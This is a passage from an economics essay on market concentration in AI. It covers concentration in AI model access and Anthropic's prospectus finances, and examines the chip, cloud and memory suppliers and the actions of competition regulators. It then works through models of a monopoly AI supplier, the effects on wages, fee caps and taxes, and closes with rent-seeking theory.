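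Open-weight models put pressure on prices. A customer can run one on its own computers or buy it from any company that hosts it, and the hosts compete on price because they all sell the same model. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Although anyone can copy such a model for free, running it takes chips, and a chip that one company is using isn't available to another. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Just storing them at one byte each would take fifteen chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece.

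The supply of open models also depends on companies having a reason to give them away. Korinek and Vipra attribute Meta's early open releases to its advertising income and its late start, which left it no other way to become a significant competitor. A company may stop releasing open models once it catches up or needs the revenue.

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with a single seller has an HHI of 10,000, and one with ten equal-sized firms has an HHI of 1,000. Du's figures for the market in access to AI models appear below, with the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI.

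| Quarter | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms | Label under 2010 US merger guidelines | Label under 2023 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Mid-2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |
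| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |

Du describes the market as "moderately concentrated" because the index fell below 2,500, the threshold that US authorities used from 2010. In December 2023 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lowered the threshold to 1,800 in new guidelines, which the FTC's new chairman kept in February 2025. By the lower threshold, the market was still highly concentrated in early 2026.

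In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points to the index. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' market shares. OpenAI had a 34% share in early 2026, so buying a company with a 2% share would have added 136 points.

The fall in the index is more reliable than its level. Du had no sales data and estimated market shares indirectly. The index also treats every company as independent, although Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and supplies its computing power. Still, OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% in three years, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% in 18 months. If the market were a strong natural monopoly, it should have become more concentrated.

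### What Anthropic earns on a dollar of sales

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October and amended it a week later. The prospectus gave outsiders detailed accounts from a leading AI developer. The table shows the first three quarters of 2026 in billions of dollars, using figures from Sacra and Lorica. The first quarter's costs are calculated by subtraction.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue left after computing | Operating profit or loss |
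|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.4 | 28% | −1.7 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 5.6 | 52% | +1.0 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 9.9 | 42% | −0.6 |

The computing column includes both the cost of serving customers' requests and the cost of training the next model. Serving is a marginal cost, because each request takes more chip time, while training is a fixed cost that does not depend on the number of requests. The share left after computing is therefore lower than the margin on serving customers.

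The 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* must therefore leave out much of the computing bill. If 85% is the margin on serving customers, serving them would have cost about $1.7 billion in the second quarter, and the other $3.8 billion of computing would have gone to training, research and similar uses. The markup would be about 6.7, far above Apple's 1.4 on songs, yet Anthropic's operating margin was only 8% that quarter, and it made a loss in the next.

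A high margin on each sale is weak evidence of monopoly profit, since any company with large fixed costs needs one to cover them. Part of the margin may also come from a chip shortage, because a high price rations scarce chips much as a high fare rations robotaxi rides.

Operating profit has the opposite weakness, because it can understate what a model earns. Anthropic pays for the next model while it sells the current one, which makes a fast-growing company look less profitable than its existing products. Its third-quarter loss also included about $2 billion to match charitable donations, without which it would have made a profit of around $1.4 billion. But Anthropic could not stop training and keep the margin, since customers move to newer models within months. Even a thin profit does not rule out market power, because companies may spend their monopoly profits on staying ahead of rivals.

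How easily customers leave is more useful evidence. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models compared badly with rivals'. Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, roughly 3.5% of third-quarter sales. These are signs of real competition among the leading companies, but they do not show whether a newcomer could join them.

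Anthropic's contracts are a bigger obstacle for newcomers than its margin. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted $630 billion in seven agreements for computing power, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The amended prospectus put total commitments at $895 billion, with about $70 billion due within a year. Customers had contracted to buy only $13.8 billion of services not yet delivered, and Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time.

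Such contracts take up capacity that start-ups might have rented, and few start-ups could sign for similar amounts. But a company that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them loses money whenever they sit idle, so, like the makers of memory chips, it has less reason to hold back output if demand weakens.

### Chips, cloud and memory

Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure, so the suppliers received more of it than any other group. Goldstein and Salib leave these suppliers out of their analysis, but they acknowledge that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains that competition leads AI developers to pass on.

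Nvidia is the obvious candidate for monopoly profits. A Wells Fargo report in February 2024 estimated its share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98%. In the quarter to late October 2025, it had revenue of $57 billion and kept about 73% of it after the direct cost of its products, and about 63% after research and other operating costs. Its margin, unlike Anthropic's, is much larger than it needs to cover its fixed costs.

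The share of AI spending that ends up with chip makers is uncertain, but a rough ceiling can be estimated. Tully reports that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. If 80% of Anthropic's computing bill went on such equipment, and all of that equipment earned Nvidia's margin, suppliers would keep about 34 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue as gross profit. The real figure is lower, because the bill also covers electricity and the cloud companies' own profit, and Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon.

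Rival chips are the main check on Nvidia. Google designs its own and now supplies them to Anthropic, its direct competitor in AI models, and AMD sells alternatives. Nvidia's protection comes partly from CUDA, the software that developers have used for years to program its chips. A rival has to match Nvidia's chips and persuade customers to rewrite or adapt their programs. Large AI companies can afford that work, so they may avoid Nvidia's prices sooner than smaller ones.

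There are fewer suppliers further up the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and AMD's, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. A second chip designer therefore adds competition in design but little factory capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 60% of the world cloud computing market. Their marketplaces also accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

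Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Each gigabyte takes about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory, so making more of it for AI leaves less memory for phones and computers, even if every factory runs at full speed. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026.

The 2026 shortages probably result from both physical limits and concentrated supply. A new chip factory takes years to build and equip, and changing who owns it would not shorten that by much. Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing power, and a company that pays extra for capacity is unlikely to be leaving its own unused. But today's capacity also depends on what a few companies chose to build earlier. The three memory makers all cut production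 during the slump of 2022 and 2023. The cuts may have been ordinary caution, since each company was losing money, but with so few suppliers, no one else could expand in their place.

High prices should draw in new factories, but factories take years to build. If prices are still far above cost once the factories ordered at the start of the boom are running, construction time will no longer be enough to explain them. It would then matter whether existing makers had built as much as they could sell at a profit or had held back to protect the price. As in the 2016 dispute over memory chips, each maker could hold back on its own without breaking US law.

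### Models held back on safety grounds

Some AI models are scarce because their makers think they are dangerous. According to Sacra, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, and the company offers it only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI also held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and released it that November after finding no strong evidence of harm.

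This is artificial scarcity, but the restriction does not necessarily waste value. The standard calculation of deadweight loss assumes that a sale affects only the buyer and the seller. If some buyers would use a model to break into hospitals' computers, the harm to other people far exceeds the cost of the chip time, and society may be better off with fewer sales.

A restriction made for safety can also be profitable for the company that imposes it. It keeps rivals from distilling the company's best model, and it may let the company use that model for its own research and products before anyone else can. To judge the motive, outsiders can check whether the company loses revenue from the restriction, whether independent testers confirm the danger, and whether access widens as safeguards improve. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5%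 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which gives some idea of what stricter enforcement might cost.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has some room to accept such losses, because it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. It also described a special share that gives its founders 50.1% of the general vote without any right to income, and a trust that can appoint most of the board. This arrangement concentrates control more than ownership, and it could support either restraint or self-interest. Mowshowitz thinks that in its prospectus Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and made clear that it would not slow down much unless others did too.

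If the leading companies agreed to release fewer models, they would raise a legal question, because they would be jointly restricting output as the Phoebus cartel did with light bulbs, even if their reasons were much better. They would probably want a government to approve the agreement, and the history of cartels suggests that government support would also make it last longer.

### What competition authorities have done

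Authorities have mostly studied the industry rather than tried to change it. The FTC asked about cloud companies' investments in AI developers in January 2024. That July it joined the Justice Department, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission in a statement warning about control of chips, data and expertise, and about partnerships that let large companies steer the market. An FTC staff report in January 2025 said such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about competitors.

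The merger reviews changed little. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it. The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use their chips more efficiently, and Nvidia completed the deal in December 2024. However, the CMA concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud computing was not working well, and recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft that could lead to binding rules.

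Regulators and courts have gone further where a company controls how rivals reach customers. In September 2025 a US judge who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised internet search barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own case. These measures help a newcomer that already has a good model, but not one that cannot get chips.

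Narechania and Sitaraman have proposed much more, including regulating AI companies' prices and services like a utility's, publicly funding competitors, and creating a publicly owned alternative. They want action before a monopolist becomes strong enough to resist it. Goldstein and Salib answer that utility regulation would be a disaster for a technology whose direction even experts can't predict, and that the best response to market power in AI models may be to do nothing for now. They also see a tension between the proposals, because utility regulation allows a single supplier while the others try to create more.

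Prices for AI models of a given ability are still falling so fast that if a regulator fixed a price now, it could easily be too high within months. The case for waiting to regulate is weaker for chips, cloud services and memory, where a new competitor needs years to build capacity. Nvidia's operating margin is already several times Anthropic's in its best quarter.

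## Models of an economy with one dominant AI supplier

The earlier monopoly example held buyers' incomes fixed. A firm that supplied AI to a whole economy would change those incomes, because its product would compete with some of its customers' work. Economists study this with general-equilibrium models, which calculate wages, prices and output together. A single supplier is hypothetical, since several companies currently compete to sell AI models, but modelling one shows how far market power could change the effect of automation on pay.

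### Why wages rise when firms compete

Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, showed that when firms compete, new technology raises the average real wage as long as machines and other investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. On his blog Digitopoly, the economist Joshua Gans traced the core of the argument to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who used a simpler economy with one good and one kind of worker. The good sells for 1, and making it takes *a* hours of work and uses up *b* units of the same good as capital. If the interest rate is r, competition pushes the price down to cost:

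w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Suppose a unit of output sells for 1 and takes 0.02 hours of labour and 0.4 units of capital, and interest is 10%. Repaying the capital with interest costs 0.44, which leaves 0.56 for labour, or a wage of 28 an hour. A new machine halves the labour to 0.01 hours but uses 0.6 units of capital. At the old wage, this method costs only 0.94, so firms expand and bid for workers until the wage reaches 34. Capital owners supply more capital but earn the same 10%, so the whole gain goes to workers. Labour's share of revenue still falls, from 56% to 34%.

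This result depends on the interest rate staying constant. If demand for the new machines pushed the rate up to 22%, the wage would fall to 26.8, and firms would still prefer the new method. The economist Ben Moll commented on Gans's post that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had overturned the result by assuming that savers do not supply unlimited capital at a constant rate. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for a lasting rise in the rate, since in standard models the long-run rate depends on growth and on how patient people are.

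The wage can also fall if competition weakens. If firms start charging 10% above cost when the new machine arrives, the wage drops to 24.9, provided nobody using the old method undercuts them. A constant markup lowers the wage both before and after the machine arrives, but the machine still raises it, from about 23.5 to 24.9 if the markup is 10%. Caselli and Manning regard rising markups as a problem of competition more than of technology.

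The condition about investment goods matters once there is more than one good. If machines get cheaper relative to what people consume, the owners of existing machines collect less in real terms. Any additional machine earns only what it adds to output, so the rest of the gain goes to workers. According to Caselli and Manning, investment goods have been getting cheaper in this way in most data. In their counterexample, a technology makes machines more useful for producing consumer goods but no easier to build. The price of machines rises, and their owners can take more than the entire gain. A permanent shortage of AI chips could have a similar effect, but one that ends when new factories open would not.

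Caselli and Manning also assume that doubling every input doubles output. If production needs an input in fixed supply, such as a rare mineral for robots, its owners may collect the gain, as landlords do in Ricardo's theory.

Caselli and Manning proved that at least one kind of worker must gain, not that every worker will. If people can move freely between occupations, relative wages stay fixed and all workers gain together. They think this is a fair description of the long run, because employment in different occupations has changed enormously while relative wages have changed much less. But their method compares settled economies before and after a change, so it does not cover the years in between, when a mid-career translator may be unable to move to another occupation.

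### AI made by workers

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, by Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik, focuses on those years and divides workers into three groups. The first group, called "replaced workers" below, does work that AI can do, and includes customer service staff and routine coders. Builders, such as machine learning engineers, make AI but could also work elsewhere. Everyone else, including nurses and teachers, neither makes AI nor competes with it.

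Unusually, the model treats AI as a product of labour, not of a stock of machines. An engineer who builds AI cannot also design cars, so AI is worth making only if it replaces enough work to justify the engineer's wage. In the simplest case, only builders make AI, and each makes A units, where one unit does the work of one replaced worker. If builders earn three times as much as the workers AI would replace, A must exceed an adoption threshold of three before anyone uses AI.

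Jackson and Kanik's monopoly example leaves out the third group and gives the other two equal numbers and equal pay, so the threshold is 1. Above that threshold, builders move into AI production. Firms can use either AI or replaced workers for the same tasks, so replaced workers' wage must equal the price of AI. If AI suppliers compete, builders must earn as much making AI as they do elsewhere, so they are paid A times as much as replaced workers.

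Retraining some replaced workers as builders does not narrow this gap, because it increases the supply of AI, which lowers the pay of those who don't retrain. It still helps those who switch to the better-paid group.

A monopolist hires fewer builders than competing suppliers would. Suppose each builder makes four units of AI (A = 4). Selling the four units made by an extra builder would lower the price of every unit. Hiring that builder would also leave fewer for other firms, which would raise the wage the monopolist pays all its builders. The monopolist therefore has market power both as a seller and as an employer. In the solved model, it employs 18% of all builders, whereas competing suppliers would employ 38%. Each of its builders earns 72 and makes AI that sells for 139, a markup of 1.9.

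With a markup of μ (and μ = 1 under competition), pay in the example is

replaced workers: 50 / √(A/μ)

builders: 50 × √(A/μ)

The table gives the results when total output before AI is 100.

| AI productivity (A) | AI market | Markup | Replaced workers' pay | Builders' pay | Supplier's profit | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI in use | – | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | Competitive | 1 | 35 | 71 | 0 | 106 |
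| 2 | Monopoly | 1.4 | 42 | 60 | 3 | 105 |
| 4 | Competitive | 1 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 125 |
| 4 | Monopoly | 1.9 | 35 | 72 | 12 | 119 |
| 9 | Competitive | 1 | 17 | 150 | 0 | 167 |
| 9 | Monopoly | 2.6 | 27 | 93 | 29 | 149 |

Replaced workers' pay falls less under monopoly because their wage equals the price of AI, which the monopolist keeps high. But output is lower, and builders lose more than replaced workers gain. At a productivity of 4, replaced workers get 10 more than under competition, builders get 28 less, and the supplier gets 12. Nurses and teachers, whose pay is a fixed share of output in the full model, would also gain less than under competition. Workers' total pay still rises above 100, because the markup grows more slowly than productivity.

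Monopoly does not change the productivity at which firms start using AI, since a supplier with no sales has no existing income to protect. In versions of the model where replaced workers can also help to make AI, they eventually all leave their old jobs for AI production, and from then on their pay rises with output. Monopoly raises the productivity at which this happens, so pay recovers later. In one such version with competitive suppliers, firms start using AI at a productivity of 2 and the last workers move at about 3.5.

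### Taxing the supplier or capping its price

In this model, output rises enough for taxes to leave every worker better off than before AI. Under competition at a productivity of 4, replaced workers lose 25 and builders gain 50. A government could take 25 from the builders and give it to the replaced workers, returning them to 50 and leaving the builders with 75. The tax rate needed to restore the replaced workers' old pay rises at first and later falls, because builders' income eventually grows faster than the others' losses. Keeping the two groups' relative pay constant requires a rate that keeps rising as AI improves.

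Under monopoly, the supplier's profit is at first too small to compensate the workers who are replaced. At a productivity of 2, replaced workers have lost 8 and the supplier earns only 3. The gap is proportionally much larger just above the adoption threshold of 1. At 1.1, the loss is about 1.2 and the profit about 0.06, because the supplier sells little and earns little on each unit. In Jackson and Kanik's example, a profit tax alone can compensate replaced workers only once productivity reaches about 5.9. Until then, the government also has to tax builders.

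A tax on builders alone would be enough to compensate replaced workers throughout the transition, but it would leave builders with less under monopoly. At a productivity of 4, they would keep 57, compared with 75 under competition. If the government also took half the supplier's profit, builders would keep about 63.

A profit tax below 100% does not reduce the shortage of AI. The supplier's profit is highest at the same price with or without the tax, so the supplier produces the same amount and the tax changes only who gets the money. A price cap set at the competitive price does remove the shortage, but on its own it would cut replaced workers' pay, from 35 to 25 at a productivity of 4. The government would therefore need to introduce the cap and the compensation together.

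Setting the cap would also be hard. The competitive price in the example falls from 35 to 25 to 17 as productivity rises from 2 to 4 to 9, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. Jackson and Kanik say that a 100% profit tax would also restore the competitive outcome, but this depends on their assumption that an owner who earns nothing at any level of output will choose to produce the competitive amount. A real owner might produce less or stop investing.

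The modeled AI supplier also has no training cost to recover, because doubling the workforce doubles AI output from the first unit on. This makes strict caps and taxes look less harmful than they would be for a company that has spent billions training a model.

Jackson and Kanik point out that the case for taxing the engineers who build AI also applies to any scarce input to AI that has other uses, such as chips, energy, land or data. Part of the gain goes to whoever owns that input, and the government could tax their income instead of the engineers'. A tax on an AI developer's profit would miss income that went to chip makers or landowners.

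### AI bought from abroad

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) consider a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. Their main model has two sectors. One contains many firms that each make a slightly different product and can replace all their unskilled workers with AI. The other, which might be care or catering, takes in the workers who lose their jobs. Each additional worker there adds less output than the last, so unskilled pay falls.

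A firm that adopts AI no longer needs unskilled workers to make its product, while other firms keep their old method. The supplier charges each adopting firm a fixed access fee and a usage fee per unit produced. Firms also pay a fixed domestic licence fee, which the government returns to households, but the AI fees go abroad.

The supplier can raise its fees only until firms would do better with the old method. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier:

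p ≤ m × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s

Here p is the usage fee, φ is the access fee and F is the licence fee. The old method has unit cost m, which includes the cost s of skilled labour that the firm needs with or without AI. The parameter σ measures how easily buyers switch between products.

Suppose the old method cost 12 a unit before AI, 4 for skilled and 8 for unskilled labour. Once most firms adopt AI, unskilled wages fall and the old method costs 10. Without an access fee, the supplier can charge at most 6 for usage, not 8, because unskilled people now work for less.

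An access fee gives the supplier a second way to collect money. In the earlier example of a monopolist with 100 identical customers, the fee wasted nothing because the number of customers was fixed. Here it discourages firms from entering the market, so buyers have fewer products to choose from. The table continues the example with σ = 3, holding wages and national income constant to simplify the arithmetic.

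| What the supplier does | Usage fee | Access fee, as a multiple of the licence fee | Number of firms (100 with no access fee) | Supplier's share of spending on the sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges for usage only | 6 | 0 | 100 | 40% |
| Combines the fees as profitably as possible | 3.4 | 0.8 | 54 | 46% |
| Faces a cap of 2 on the usage fee | 2 | 1.8 | 36 | 44% |

When the government caps the usage fee at 2, the supplier more than doubles its access fee and keeps nearly the same share of spending. Each product becomes cheaper, but a third of the firms disappear, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly, so buyers gain nothing. The supplier always charges up to the point where the old method would be just as good, and a cap on one fee does not move that point. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government has to regulate both fees. They also recommend helping displaced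 workers become productive elsewhere, for instance by spending more on health care and education.

The country as a whole can end up worse off than without AI. In the example with only a usage fee, AI cuts the unit cost from 12 to 10. If households spend half their income on the sector's products, this raises the buying power of a given income by about 10%. But a fifth of all household spending now goes to the foreign supplier. If this reduces national income by more than about 9%, the loss outweighs the benefit of lower prices. Individual firms have no reason to consider this loss when deciding whether to adopt AI.

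### Does dearer AI protect jobs?

Unskilled workers can lose twice in this model, and Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". They lose first when cheap AI pushes them into worse-paid work. If the supplier later raises its price, they lose again because the goods they buy cost more and the country's income falls. Their old jobs do not return, since firms have already reorganised and a slightly higher fee is not enough to make firms switch back.

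In Jackson and Kanik's model, by contrast, a higher AI price helps the workers AI has replaced. The results differ because firms in this model can mix AI and people freely, so they use a little less AI and a few more people when the price rises. Athey and Scott Morton also looked at gradual adjustment, in a simpler trade model, and found that a higher AI price usually helps the workers AI has hurt. But if AI is so cheap that it has replaced much of the skilled work as well, the sector's remaining workers are mostly unskilled, and a higher price shrinks the sector and hurts those workers.

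Even when adoption is all-or-nothing, the second harm may not occur. If the sector that takes in displaced workers needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, more expensive AI can raise unskilled wages by moving some skilled workers into that sector as well. The harm is also less likely when households spend little on products made by firms that use AI.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) used US data to calculate what AI companies with social aims should charge. By their calculations, a company that cares about both its profit and overall welfare should charge closer to marginal cost than a profit-maximiser would. One that mainly wants to keep the labour market stable should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, which would have to make such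 a choice. A high price protects jobs only if it leads employers to keep more workers. If they have already switched to AI, it raises costs without restoring jobs.

The best evidence would come from employers whose AI costs change for reasons unrelated to their own business, such as a supplier's sudden price rise or the withdrawal of a model. Researchers could check whether those employers then hire more people for the affected tasks, and whether price rises restore as many jobs as price cuts of the same size removed. If they restore far fewer, Athey and Scott Morton's model is the better guide.

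Existing estimates measure the use of AI rather than hiring. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI models is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. In the example with only a usage fee, the same cut would raise use by only about 6% among firms that had already adopted AI. The higher estimate may mean that some buyers are still deciding how much work to give to AI. But it is preliminary, and some of the extra use may come from new tasks that don't replace any workers.

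Actual industries may also fall between the two models. Even if each firm makes an all-or-nothing choice, firms differ in how much AI saves them. A price rise would then send the firms that save the least back to their old methods first, and employment across an industry would change gradually. Athey and Scott Morton rule this out by assuming that the firms in each sector are identical. Returning to the old methods probably gets harder over time, as firms lose the staff and knowledge those methods need.

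### One supplier, foreign profits and no new inventions

Both sets of results depend on there being a single supplier. If rivals sold equally good AI, Jackson and Kanik's markup would shrink towards 1, which would raise output and builders' pay but lower the pay of replaced workers. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a cheap open-weight alternative would limit the fees much as the old method does. Countries with few domestic suppliers may still have less competition than the world market, because not every AI company adapts its products to a small country.

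Where the profits go matters as much. Jackson and Kanik assume they stay in the country, where the government can tax them. A country that imports its AI may be unable to tax the supplier's profits, so even at a productivity above 5.9 it could not count on a profit tax to compensate its workers. It would have to regulate both fees, tax residents who gain from AI, or bargain with the supplier. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that control over access to data or to the financial system could give a government bargaining power.

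Profits can have this effect even when they stay in the country. Athey and Scott Morton consider their model a useful approximation for a country whose own AI company earns the profits but whose population receives little of them. These profits would still count as national income, so the country as a whole would lose less than one that imports its AI. Its government could also tax them, although the owners might use their wealth to resist.

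Neither model includes inventions that the supplier would make only in the hope of profit. Athey and Scott Morton warn that limiting profits too tightly could weaken the incentive to develop better AI, and Jackson and Kanik leave the question to future research. In both models' formulas, pay depends on the AI's productivity divided by the supplier's markup (A/μ), so workers earn the same under a monopolist with a productivity of 4 and a markup of 1.9 as under competing suppliers with a productivity of about 2.1. For workers as a whole to earn more under that monopoly, its AI would have to be nearly twice as productive as the AI that competitors would have developed. That higher productivity would lower the pay of replaced workers unless the government used some of the extra output to compensate them.

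## Rent-seeking: spending to win or keep a monopoly

A government that can cap the price of AI or tax its supplier's profit can also protect that profit, and the people who stand to gain or lose will spend money to influence the choice. In the 1960s the American economist Gordon Tullock argued that monopoly profit leads to waste because people use up labour and materials trying to get it. Economists had long treated the profit as a transfer from buyers to owners and counted only the deadweight loss as waste.

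### The cost that profit figures hide

*The Welfare Costs of Monopolies, Tariffs, and Theft* (Tullock, 1967) responded to studies like Harberger's, which had found that monopoly cost society almost nothing. Robert Mundell had warned that if such results stood, someone would conclude that economics had "ceased to be important". Harvey Leibenstein suggested that firms sheltered from competition let their costs rise. Tullock doubted that owners would give up profit so easily.

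Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm in a competitive industry that makes no economic profit but would earn $100 if its rivals disappeared. It can drive them out for $99. If it does, its accounts show a profit of $1. A researcher who looks for monopoly in profit rates, as Harberger did, will find hardly any, even though buyers are paying the full monopoly price.

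Tullock compared monopoly to theft. A stolen radio still works, so the theft only moves it from one house to another. But the chance to steal radios draws people into burglary, and their neighbours buy locks. Likewise, a complete account of monopoly's costs includes what the would-be monopolist spends to win the monopoly and what customers spend to prevent it.

Three better-known journals rejected Tullock's article, and few people read it in the journal that published it. The idea became famous and got its name when Anne Krueger reached it independently in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). She studied import licences in India and Turkey, which let their holders buy goods cheaply abroad and sell them at high domestic prices. Where governments shared out licences in proportion to factory size, firms had reason to build capacity they did not need. Where every applicant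 got a share, too many small wholesalers went into business. Where officials chose who got licences, firms paid for trips to the capital and hired officials' relatives, and graduates waited for government jobs that came with bribes.

Krueger valued the rents at 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and those from import licences alone at about 15% of Turkey's in 1968. These figures measure the value of the rents, since nobody had recorded what people spent to win them. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) estimated the cost at 30% to 45% of national output by assuming that this spending equalled the rents, so the estimate is reliable only if that assumption holds.

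The legal scholar Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, set out two conditions for the assumption that firms together spend as much as a monopoly is worth. Anyone must be able to compete for the monopoly, and competing must not become more expensive as more people try. Firms then spend until the last dollar adds only a dollar to their expected profit. Ten firms with equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million will spend $100,000 each. The winner looks very profitable, and the nine failed attempts rarely appear in statistics. Bribery does not prevent this spending either, because people then compete to become the officials who take the bribes.

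Under Posner's assumptions, the cost of a monopoly is the deadweight loss plus the whole monopoly profit. In the earlier market with no production cost, that is 1,250 plus 2,500, or three times the deadweight loss alone. Perfect price discrimination makes the total higher. It removes the deadweight loss but raises the profit to 5,000, and firms might spend that much to win the monopoly.

Some contest spending produces something useful, such as a patented invention or a better AI model. Spending is wasted when it changes only who gets the prize.

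### Tullock's contest

Tullock later offered a formula for how much people spend, which Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, explain. In its simplest form it works like a raffle. If a contestant spends x and all the others together spend X, the contestant wins with probability x/(x + X). For a prize worth V, the expected gain is

V × x/(x + X) − x

It pays to spend more until another dollar adds only a dollar to the expected prize, which happens when V × X/(x + X)² = 1. With n equal contestants, X is (n − 1)x, and each spends

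x = V × (n − 1)/n²

Two contestants for a prize of 100 spend 25 each, or 50 in all, and each can expect a net gain of 25. Ten contestants spend 9 each, or 90 in all, and each can expect a net gain of only 1. As more people enter, total spending approaches 100.

If the biggest spender always wins, even two contestants can spend as much as the prize is worth. If the prize is worth 100 and one contestant plans to spend 40, the other can win with 41, so neither can settle on a fixed amount. Both choose their spending at random, and on average they spend 100 between them, according to Hillman and Long (2017) in *Rent Seeking*.

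Contestants spend much less when their stakes differ. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 and wants a rule that would keep out its only possible rival. If the rival got in, competition would leave each firm with a profit of 30. The monopolist therefore has 70 to lose and the rival 30 to gain. Under Tullock's formula, the monopolist spends 14.7, the rival spends 6.3, and the monopolist wins 70% of the time. Together they spend 21, a small part of the profit the rule protects.

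### Why there is so little lobbying

By this reasoning, lobbying should be a huge industry. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the US market for new vehicles in 2019, worth nearly half a trillion dollars, with the $70 million that the whole car industry spent on lobbying. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of those sales would have happened whatever the government did. Still, Tullock thought it was a puzzle that firms spend so little on lobbying.

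His main explanation was that voters punish politicians for obvious favours, so governments have to disguise them, and a disguised favour is worth less to the people who get it. He gave the example of a city that wants to please its bus drivers. Taxpayers would notice if it simply raised the drivers' pay, so it runs nearly empty buses on extra routes. Much of the money goes on fuel and unneeded buses. The drivers have less to compete for, which reduces rent-seeking, but the extra fuel and buses are wasted.

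Tullock's other explanation was that interest groups consist of many people, each of whom would rather let the others pay. Hillman and Ursprung adapt the formula to this case: a group that cannot make its members contribute spends no more than a single member would. In the zero-cost market, the owner gains 2,500 a year from the monopoly and the buyers together lose 3,750, or 3.75 each if there are 1,000 of them. Under this formula, the two sides spend less than 4 in total, and the owner wins more than 99.8% of the time, although the buyers together have more at stake.

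So low spending may mean that the contest is one-sided, not that the monopoly does little harm. The buyers still pay the high price.

Karam Kang's study of US energy lobbying found that modest spending can also pay because the policies at stake can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to LSE's summary (2015), an unopposed group would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of becoming law by 1.2 percentage points. That breaks even only if the policy is worth at least $250 million to the group, but many are worth far more, and Kang put the average return at 137% to 152%. Opposing groups' efforts partly cancelled out.

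Some researchers doubt that money buys much in politics. In *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder found that US campaign giving had not risen appreciably as a share of the economy in over a century, and that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. Their work predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, which opened the way to unlimited independent election spending by companies. Firms can also gain influence through charitable giving, political connections, public advocacy and "dark money", whose donors stay hidden, according to *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025). Totals for lobbying and contributions leave these channels out.

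### Owners who want longer patents or fewer licences

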